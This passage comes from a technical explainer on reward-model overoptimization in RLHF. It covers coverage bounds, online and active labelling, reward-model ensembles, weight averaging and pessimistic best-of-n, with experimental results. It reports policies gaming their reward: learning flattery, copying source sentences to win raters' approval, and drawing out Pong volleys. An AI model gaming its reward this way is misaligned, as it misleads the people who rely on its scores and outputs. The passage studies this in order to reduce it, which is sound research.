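where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The proof takes two steps. The policy's average error equals the average over the labelled distribution of each response's error multiplied by its ratio π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of such a product is at most the typical size of the errors times the typical size of the ratios, which is c.

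The example from Gans shows the effect with a common good response A (49%), a common mediocre one B (49%) and a rare overrated one C (2%). Adding a constant to all the rewards makes them right on average without changing any comparison, and leaves a typical error of 0.10. The table shows how the policy changes as the penalty β gets weaker. A positive error in the last column means the reward model overestimates the policy's quality.

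| β | Share of C | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 0.002 | 100% | 3.9 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The reward model and its error on the labelled distribution are the same in every row; only the policy changes. By the last row, the reward model overestimates the policy's quality by more than four times its typical error, because the policy now produces only C.

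The prompts can shift as well as the responses. Tang and colleagues show that c is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for responses, so if each is 3, c can be as high as 9. They do not convert either coefficient into a number of comparisons. A team can reduce the prompt coefficient by labelling prompts like those its users send, and the response coefficient by labelling responses like those of the optimized policy.

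### From coverage back to nats

In the setting that Zhu and colleagues studied, a reward model's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. If the same holds here, keeping the error bound constant requires M to grow in proportion to c², so moving from the second row of the table to the last would take roughly 25 times as many comparisons.

The coefficient is also related to the KL divergence. c² is always at least e^K, and the two are equal when the policy is the reference policy restricted to some fraction of its outputs. Keeping one response in a hundred gives K = log 100 = 4.6 nats and c² = 100. For best-of-n, c² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. In these cases the number of comparisons, M, has to grow exponentially with K, so K can grow only logarithmically with M. The square-root-log law leads to the same rule through a different argument, which makes the rule more believable than either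 argument does alone.

The coverage bound describes the worst case and can be very loose. At 14 nats from the reference policy, c is at least 1,100. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the bound then guarantees nothing unless the typical error is below 0.001. Yet Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policy at that distance did produce better summaries. Some of the comparisons used to train its reward model included summaries from earlier optimized policies, which improved coverage. The worst case also requires the remaining errors to be concentrated on the responses the policy came to favour, and they presumably were not.

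KL divergence can just as easily make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the reference policy divides its answers equally between two styles, and optimization raises the share of one style to 75%. The KL divergence is 0.13 nats, and c is 1.1. Now suppose the policy instead keeps 99% of its answers and replaces the other 1% with a response that the reference policy would give once in 100 million tries. The KL divergence is still 0.13 nats, but c is 100. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves that, for this reason, penalizing KL divergence has a worse worst case than penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is (c² − 1)/2. According to the paper, the difference is small when training can't move the policy far from the reference policy.

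For best-of-n, theorists have worked out the effect of a reward model's errors in more detail. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the selected responses with those of some good policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

c² / n + ε√n,

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's outputs, and c here measures how well the reference policy covers the good policy. The first term shrinks with more samples, because a good response is more likely to be among them. The second grows, because so is a badly overrated one. With ε = 0.05, the second term reaches 1 at 400 samples, which is the entire range of rewards. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow in this way.

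Under the worst-case guarantee, the best number of samples is proportional to (c²/ε)^(2/3). If ε shrinks like 1/√M, that number grows with the cube root of M, so eight times as many comparisons support twice as many samples. Under the square-root-log law, the number of samples can grow in proportion to M. A thousand times as many comparisons would therefore justify 6.9 more nats under the square-root-log law but only 2.3 under the worst-case guarantee. Real reward models probably fall between the two, since their errors are neither harmless noise nor deliberately placed on the highest-scoring responses.

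Neither better algorithms nor more computing can fully compensate for a reward model that is wrong about the responses that matter. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that uses a reward model with typical error ε to select among the reference policy's responses can have a shortfall of at least cε/4.

### A small error on ordinary answers, a large one after optimization

An experiment on flattery shows how much the location of the labels can matter. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answer trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. Before optimization, it chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing it against a proxy reward from an AI judge, which was instructed to reward agreement with the user, raised its error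 rate to 37.7%.

The researchers then corrected the judge with 256 true labels, each marking one answer as right or wrong, and recalculated the optimized policy. When the labelled answers came from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33%. About 97% of those answers were correct, so labelling them left most of the judge's mistakes in place. When the researchers instead labelled answers from a distribution in which half were wrong, the error rate fell to 2.1%, lower than before any optimization.

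Labelling every answer to every question at least once would have taken more than 14,000 draws from the original model, compared with 450 from the other distribution. That is about 31 times as many, close to what the theory predicts when the original model makes the relevant mistake about once in 32 answers.

The advantage would probably be smaller with a human dataset than it was in the experiment. Each label in the experiment corrected the judge's score for only one answer to one question, whereas a reward model trained on a few dozen cases of flattery could learn to mark it down elsewhere. The labels also judged single answers instead of comparing them. But a reward model can only generalize from mistakes that appear in its data, and 256 answers from the original model would contain about eight.

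## Which comparisons to label, and when

In the flattery experiment, the most useful labels were on answers that the original model rarely gave, and the researchers knew in advance which mistake to look for. But a team usually discovers what its reward model overrates only when a policy starts producing it. The team can spread the labelling over training and judge what the policy writes at each stage. It can also choose the pairs that seem likely to improve the reward model most. The evidence for spreading out the labelling is more consistent than the evidence for choosing pairs.

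### Labels before training and labels during it

In experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected some comparisons at the start and the rest while the agent learned. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent. The labelling rate then fell gradually, halving by the time the agent had taken two million steps. The early labels gave the agent a usable initial reward, and the later ones corrected it as the agent reached new situations.

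The researchers also tried collecting every comparison at the start, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and about 5,000 for each game. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The researchers think this happened because an agent meets different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player presumably loses many points and wins few, so its clips would give the reward model much more information about losing than about scoring. Labeling errors didn't cause the failure, because the simulated labels contained none.

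Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought this question to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four responses. In offline collection, all the responses came from the original model. In online collection, the team started with N₀ labels and kept adding more from the current policy, up to a total of N. Training lasted two million episodes, each a single response from the policy, and the schedule was

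labels by episode n = N₀ + (N − N₀) · [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²].

Halfway through training, the term in square brackets is 0.75, so the team had collected three-quarters of the additional labels by that point. They retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time on all the labels collected by then.

The table shows how often people preferred the policy trained with online labels to one trained with the same number of offline labels. Each figure comes from 1,024 inputs, with three people voting on each input.

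| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarizing news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Timing made no clear difference on the two style tasks. These tasks needed few labels, since 20,000 offline labels gave about the same results as 5,000. The continuations were only about 24 tokens long, and the researchers point out that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

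The advantage on summaries is less certain than it looks, because each figure compares single training runs. In the same set of comparisons, the policy trained on 60,000 online labels beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of the Reddit posts. More labels should not make a policy worse, so differences between runs could easily reach ten points.

The online policies also learned to win raters' approval in a way the researchers did not intend, by mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. New labels correct a reward model where it disagrees with the raters, but they also reinforce any shortcut the raters take.

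Online collection had made poor labeling harder to notice. Labels had to come back quickly, so the reward model had sometimes already trained on a careless rater's choices by the time the system identified that person. The software was also complicated, and a bug in any part could stop the whole process. The team recommended working in batches: train a reward model, optimize a policy against it, collect labels on the new policy's outputs, and repeat.

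Later projects followed this pattern. In Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues retrained on new comparisons about once a week. As a test, they trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from their early models and another using the same number from a mixture of early and more recent models, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Meta also used its latest chat models for each weekly batch of Llama 2 comparisons, so that the reward model would stay accurate on their outputs.

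### What repeated rounds add

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much repeated rounds should help. Suppose a policy moves a total distance d, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, in k rounds of d/k each. Before every round, the team trains a new reward model on fresh labels. One round then raises gold reward by

(d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)).

Adding up k rounds gives

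R = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k),

which is b·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance. With the made-up coefficients used earlier, a = 0.6 and b = 0.24, a single round peaks at a distance of 4.5 with a gold reward of 1.08. Covering that distance in two rounds would add 0.75, and covering it in four would add 1.49.

The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that two rounds of length 2 take the policy a distance of 4 from its starting point. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their experiments, where the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They did not test the prediction. The prediction must fail for very large k, since otherwise a team could raise gold reward without limit by making the rounds shorter.

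Keeping a and b constant is hard. The formula counts rounds, not labels, and each new round presumably needs about as many new comparisons as the first to produce an equally good reward model. A team that splits a fixed labeling budget equally among four rounds has only a quarter of the labels for the first, which would raise b. Later comparisons may also be harder to make. On the Reddit summaries, raters seemed to agree less often once reinforcement learning had improved the policy, though that estimate was imprecise.

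Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four full rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained a small proxy reward model on these comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

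Gold reward rose and overoptimization shrank over the rounds, though a little overoptimization remained in every version after the fourth. For most versions, the gains slowed after the third round. The formula predicts diminishing gains when a team divides a fixed distance into more rounds, but here each round was a full training run. If the coefficients had stayed constant, a policy that carried on from one round to the next should have gained as much in the fourth round as in the first. The slowdown suggests that the coefficients get worse, or that a policy this small was nearing the limit of how much it could improve.

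Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did much better than those trained only on the latest round, or on a sample of constant size drawn from every round. Old labels evidently remain useful after the policy has changed. Pooling also increased the training set from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, so the improvement reflects more labels as well as fresher ones. The first round, with only 1,000 comparisons, fell below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues had found in their experiments. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues had instead kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight.

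Restarting each round from the original policy, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the safest option. It discards the previous round's progress along with its mistakes. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model. This is another reason to doubt that the gains from separate rounds can simply be added together.

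### Reweighting the labels a team already has

Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of a new round without new labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

w = [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] · [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the responses. If the current policy is twice as likely to give each response, the comparison counts four times. With unlimited data, the reweighted comparisons lead to the same reward model as comparisons of the current policy's own outputs. This would remove the error that extra labels on the old policy's outputs can't reduce.

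With limited data, a few comparisons can receive most of the weight. A standard estimate of the effective number of comparisons is M divided by the average of w². If people compared independent samples from π₀, that average is c⁴, where c is the coverage coefficient, because each of the two responses contributes a factor of c². At c = 2, the effective number for 64,000 comparisons is about 4,000. For a policy 14 nats from its starting point, c⁴ is more than a trillion, so a single comparison could easily outweigh all the others.

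Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights, in part by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. This controls the variance but also removes most of the correction.

The method still produced better policies. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's response over the dataset's reference response.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Reward model retrained once | Retrained twice |
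|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from another part of the method, a change to the KL penalty. Each time the researchers retrain the reward model, they start measuring the penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. In a separate test on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time, changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The new penalty accounts for about two-thirds of that gain. The remaining four points are a difference between single runs, and runs of the same method typically differed by two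 or three points.

Weakening the original penalty did not work as well, so moving the reference point does more than give the policy extra freedom. The benefit of reweighting was clearer on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers didn't flatten the weights. Three stages brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while standard training stalled. A paragraph of text can vary in far more ways than a two-dimensional action, and a long-trained policy may write paragraphs that resemble nothing in the old data, which reweighting cannot supply judgments about.

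### Two reasons for a reward model to be unsure

A team collecting new labels can choose which pairs to send to people. If the reward model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred because it was trained on too few similar responses, a label would help. The prediction can also be 50% because many labels have shown that people like both responses equally, in which case another label will be close to a coin flip. Statisticians call uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from inherent randomness aleatoric.

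Training several reward models helps to distinguish close calls from pairs that the existing labels don't settle. Suppose five reward models estimate the probability that people will prefer response A to response B. If all five estimate 50%, they have probably learned that the pair is a close call. If they estimate 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.08 instead of zero. The existing labels are consistent with very different estimates, so a new label for this pair would rule some of them out.

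In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labeled comparisons. They considered ten times as many new pairs of clips as they needed and asked for labels on the pairs where the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They called their method a crude approximation and said it would be better to estimate how useful each label would be.

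Rater error can't be the reason, since this test also used a program's perfect labels. One likely problem is that three reward models give only a rough measure of disagreement. If their predictions follow a normal distribution, the typical error in the estimated variance is as large as the variance itself, whereas with 100 reward models it is about 14% of the variance. Choosing the pairs with the highest estimates also favours pairs whose disagreement is overestimated. Disagreement can also be greatest on strange clips that have little to do with the task, and labels on those would teach the reward model something the agent may not need.

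### Spending labels on near ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule for a team that wants its reward model to pick the right winner in every pair. For each pair, they estimate the gap between the two rewards and a margin of error for that gap. The rule asks people about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated gap.

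The table shows how this works for three made-up pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

Zhao and Jun choose pair B, the only one whose winner is still in doubt. Pair A has the largest margin of error and pair C has the smallest gap, so a rule based on only one of those measures would choose a pair whose winner is already clear.

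The savings can provably be large in a simple case. Suppose there are d separate questions about people's preferences, and a label on one gives no information about the others. Settling a question takes a number of labels proportional to 1/gap². One question has a small gap, ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A method that reduces every margin of error equally keeps labeling all d questions until the hardest is settled, so it needs about d/ε² labels. The near-tie rule stops labeling each question once it is settled, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 questions and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, in units of the labels needed to settle a question with a gap of 1.

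Half of those 200 units go to the question where a mistake does the least harm, because a policy loses little by choosing the worse of two responses that differ by only 0.1 in reward. The rule therefore favors accuracy, which can improve without much gain in the policy. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions as well as identify the preferred response, but they leave open how its performance affects the policy trained on it.

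The researchers tested the near-tie rule on Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, training only the final layer of a reward model based on Gemma 2. The system chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The near-tie rule gave higher accuracy than random choice and four other selection methods. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then scored the picks with two larger reward models. The near-tie rule again did best, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Choosing the best of eight responses moves a policy at most 1.2 nats, so the test does not show how such a reward model would perform under heavy optimization.

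Very lopsided pairs are also a problem, because their labels reveal little about how far apart the two responses are. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the lower-scoring response will win about once in 150 comparisons if it trails by 5 points, and about once in 22,000 if it trails by 10. According to *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, this problem affects tasks such as questions with objectively correct answers. Earlier online methods, whether or not they selected pairs actively, could need a number of labels that grew exponentially with the range of rewards. The paper proposes a method for which that number grows only polynomially.

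Active selection may also add little when the policy already supplies a good variety of pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it on small modern language models that were trained with DPO and kept producing new responses for labelling. It gave little or no benefit over random choice under several judges. The paper attributes this to the variety of the responses and to how much the models had already learned in pretraining. It tested only one strategy, which chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by the difference in reward between the two responses. Entropy measures how spread out predictions are, so on its own it doesn't separate missing knowledge from real ties.

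### One label where offline training needs ten

The strongest result in favour of active selection comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which updated the policy and the reward model together. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024), found that choosing pairs by uncertainty could significantly improve a reward model, but it left the policy's weights fixed.

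The researchers started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human rater. For each pair of answers, it picked one at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The researchers collected one choice for each of 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from coding to creative writing. They then used 1,000 other prompts to measure how often the simulated rater would prefer the trained policy's answer to the original model's.

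They compared four ways of using the labels:

- Offline: collect all the labels on the original model's responses, train a reward model, then optimize the policy.
- Periodic: do the same in rounds of 25,600 labels, using the newest policy's responses each time and retraining from the beginning on all the labels so far.
- Online: update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the rater compares two chosen at random.
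- Information-directed: work as in the online version, but choose the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.

The last version adds 100 small output networks, or heads, to the reward model to find the most informative pair. Each head combines a network with fixed random weights and another that learns from the labels. The heads agree where there are enough relevant labels for the trained networks to compensate for the random ones, and their random differences remain elsewhere. The 16 responses form 120 pairs, and the system selects for labeling the one whose predicted probabilities have the highest variance across the heads. The heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

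One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice decides which answer is right.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the policy update. For a response Y compared with Y′, the strength of the update is

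p(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the reward model's estimate and ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, training pushes the better response up with a strength of 0.2 and the worse one down with a strength of 0.2. With ε = 0.02, these become 0.22 and 0.18. The paper doesn't explain why such a small change works. One possibility is that pushing a response down moves its probability to other responses, which may be worse, and the nudge gives the policy a slight overall preference for responses it already writes. Stopping earlier or using a lower learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse policies.

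With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched the offline version with 200,000. Much of this tenfold reduction comes from labelling the current policy's responses and updating after every batch, rather than from selecting which comparisons to label, since the periodic and online versions also did much better than the offline one.

The versions also differed in how they used the reward model. The offline policy learned from random pairs of its own responses. The online and information-directed policies also learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, which gives a stronger signal without using any labels. This may have widened the gap, although the researchers tuned each version separately and used the offline version's best checkpoint. Comparing the online and information-directed versions is the fairest test of selection, because both update the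 policy in the same way. Information-directed exploration did better, even though the online version already used fresh responses. This result is more encouraging than the one for DPO in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and the better measure of uncertainty may be part of the reason.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow. They project that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion offline. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

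win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each version's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each version (unrelated to those in the overoptimization formulas). The win rate is 50% when n = a. After that, the share of losses falls by the same proportion with every doubling of n.

Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed ones. The saving grows as n raised to the power (b₁/b₀ − 1), where b₁ is the fitted constant for the information-directed version and b₀ is the one for the offline version. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b₁/b₀ is about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.9, with the same saving at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be about 340-fold. A modest error in the fitted constants can therefore change the projection substantially.

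The projection also goes far beyond the data. There is one choice for each of 200,000 prompts, so neither curve can include a measurement beyond 200,000 labels. Projecting to a million labels extends the information-directed curve at least fivefold, and projecting to a billion extends the offline curve at least 5,000-fold.

The curve's shape is uncertain that far out, because the win rate approaches 100%. On some prompts, such as a request for a one-word classification, the original model already gives the best possible answer, so no policy can do better than a tie. If 10% of prompts were like this, the highest possible win rate would be 95%. Close to such a ceiling, a tiny improvement in the win rate can correspond to an enormous number of labels, so the projected saving would be a poor measure of how much the policy had improved. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold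 saving is a guess based on extending two curves that may both bend.

Neither figure conflicts with the square-root-log law, which assumes that people compare pairs chosen in advance. The law's label limit grows slowly because excellent responses are rare among random samples. An online method samples from a policy already better than the original, so excellent responses are more common. The law's KL limit still applies to online methods, but Asghari and colleagues do not report how far their policies moved from the original.

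The law also implies that if each label helps equally with every prompt, going from 20,000 fixed comparisons to 200,000 raises the limit on gold reward by only 11%, and going from a million to a billion raises it by 22%. So even a small improvement in method can replace a very large number of labels.

The biggest uncertainty is how large the saving would be with human raters. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the final policies. If it overrates a certain style, a method that learns its preferences faster will also learn that error faster, and the win rate will rise as though the policy had improved. A separate judge could have revealed this problem. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes, whereas people can have circular preferences or share biases. Pairs on which 100 heads disagree may also be unusually hard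 for people to judge.

Human labels also take time. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels require more than 300 updates, and training has to pause for raters before each one. If a batch took an hour, training would take 13 days of continuous labelling, and quality control would come under the same pressure that led Ziegler and colleagues to recommend larger batches. The periodic version is closer to how companies have collected human labels, but its first new round began only after 25,600 labels. By then, the information-directed version had already matched the performance of offline training on 200,000 labels. The results therefore don't show how much of the reduction in labels would remain with rounds of a few thousand, which would be more practical for human raters.

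## Making the same comparisons withstand more optimization

Fresh labels on a policy's latest outputs can correct a reward model, but training has to wait for the raters. Other methods get more out of the comparisons a team already has by training several reward models on the same labels, limiting how much a high score can change the policy, or varying the reward during training. Most of them reduce the decline in gold reward, and a few prevented it under the conditions tested.

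### Three models scoring two responses

Some of a reward model's errors depend on random choices in training, such as the starting weights of its final layer and the order of the comparisons. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random choices. If one member overrates a response because of those choices, the others may not.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies them to two made-up responses, with λ = 0.5.

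| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The mean still favours B, because model 1's very high score outweighs the two low ones. The two cautious rules favour A.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its labels for 46,000 prompts, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the cautious rules for combining their scores showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores did lead to overoptimization when the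 labels were noisy.

With PPO, which can move a policy much farther, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the decline with no notable loss of gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered gold reward substantially. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, so the advantage here probably comes from the more cautious score.

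The researchers also tracked disagreement within the ensemble during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean evidently led the policy towards responses that some members overrated. Ensembles still helped when the training set was larger, so their benefit adds to that of more labels. Most of the benefit from ensembles came from the first four members.

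### Why the members share mistakes

Coste and colleagues started every ensemble member from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how this affects an ensemble, using human comparisons of Reddit summaries and chat answers. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

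The reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, but two models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining agreed more, even about responses that models with different pretraining scored much lower.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and an independent part. Averaging k members leaves an error variance of

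Var(shared) + Var(independent) / k.

If the total variance is 1 and the shared part is 0.8, averaging five members reduces the total only to 0.84, and adding more members can never bring it below 0.8. If separate pretraining lowers the shared part to 0.5, averaging five members reduces the total to 0.6. The variance penalty has the same weakness, because disagreement between members reflects only the independent part of the variance.

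On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model judged the results. Summaries selected by best-of-n beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. With reinforcement learning, the judge's scores eventually fell for many single models and shared-pretraining ensembles, but for separately pretrained ensembles they fell only when the members were the smallest size. However, the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

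Some failures persisted even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format, so the labels did not obviously favour lists. After reinforcement learning, about half the answers were lists, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when any of three of its five members did so alone. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty about close calls, but their members can agree on a wrong score for responses far from the training data.

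This helps explain why their conclusions were less optimistic than those of Coste and colleagues. Random label flips create different errors in each ensemble member, whereas a human preference for slightly longer summaries biases every member in the same direction. The experiments also differed in models and tasks, so the type of label may not be the only reason.

Combining scores also requires a common zero point, but comparisons leave it arbitrary for each prompt. If one member added ten points to every answer to a prompt, the worst-case rule would ignore that member on that prompt, and the variance would be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

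### One model from many

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses less computation by giving a single network three final layers, or heads. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the heads reduced the decline in gold reward under PPO. Because the heads share almost the whole network, they probably also share more errors than separate models do.

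Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different settings and data orders, and sometimes from different checkpoints of the starting policy. They then average the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

If the models differed only in their final layers, averaging their weights would give the same result as averaging their scores, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations. The two methods give different results because the lower layers also differ. Each training run memorises different mislabelled comparisons, and Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the weights, unlike averaging the scores, removes much of this memorisation while keeping the patterns that all runs learned.

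On summarization, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, according to an automatic measure that Ramé and colleagues call a preference oracle. Gold reward still collapsed eventually, but it did so later when they averaged six or ten models than when they averaged two.

Averaging weights works only if the models start from the same pretrained network, since weights from separate pretraining runs do not correspond. The method therefore can't use the separate pretraining that made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues more robust. It also produces only one score, so there is no disagreement between models to penalize.

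### Selecting responses more cautiously

Best-of-n has no setting for caution apart from the number of samples. Huang and colleagues add one in a rule they call inference-time pessimism, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by

max(0, (r − λ) / β),

where r is the response's score and β controls the degree of caution. The threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to one, and responses that score below it are never chosen. In practice, a program draws n responses to estimate λ, then draws n more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. It returns the first response it accepts.

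This multiplier grows in proportion to the score, while the multiplier under the standard KL penalty grows exponentially. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the exponential rule can multiply odds by 485 million, but the proportional rule can make a response at most about 20 times as common.

The example from Gans, with its rare overrated response C, shows the effect.

| β | Share of C, exponential | Quality | Share of C, proportional | Quality |
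|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.861 | 5% | 0.874 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 | 8% | 0.861 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 | 12% | 0.842 |
| 0.002 | 100% | 0.401 | 23% | 0.784 |

β weights a different penalty in each rule, so policies in the same row have not moved equally far. But the proportional rule also has the higher peak, 0.878 against 0.862, because it eliminates the mediocre response B while C is still below 5%. It still fails at β = 0.0004, where it too produces only C.

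Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the pessimistic rule with the best β has a worst-case shortfall of cε, where ε is the reward model's typical error and c measures coverage. Best-of-n with the best number of samples can guarantee only (cε)^(2/3). If cε is 0.01, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.046. If ε shrinks like 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons, cutting the guaranteed shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons with the pessimistic rule and 1,000 times as many with best-of-n.

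For a fixed β, drawing more samples can't push performance below a guaranteed level. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy did not decline. The best β depends on c and ε, which nobody knows in advance, so a team still has to tune it against some reliable measure of quality.

### Guarding against regret

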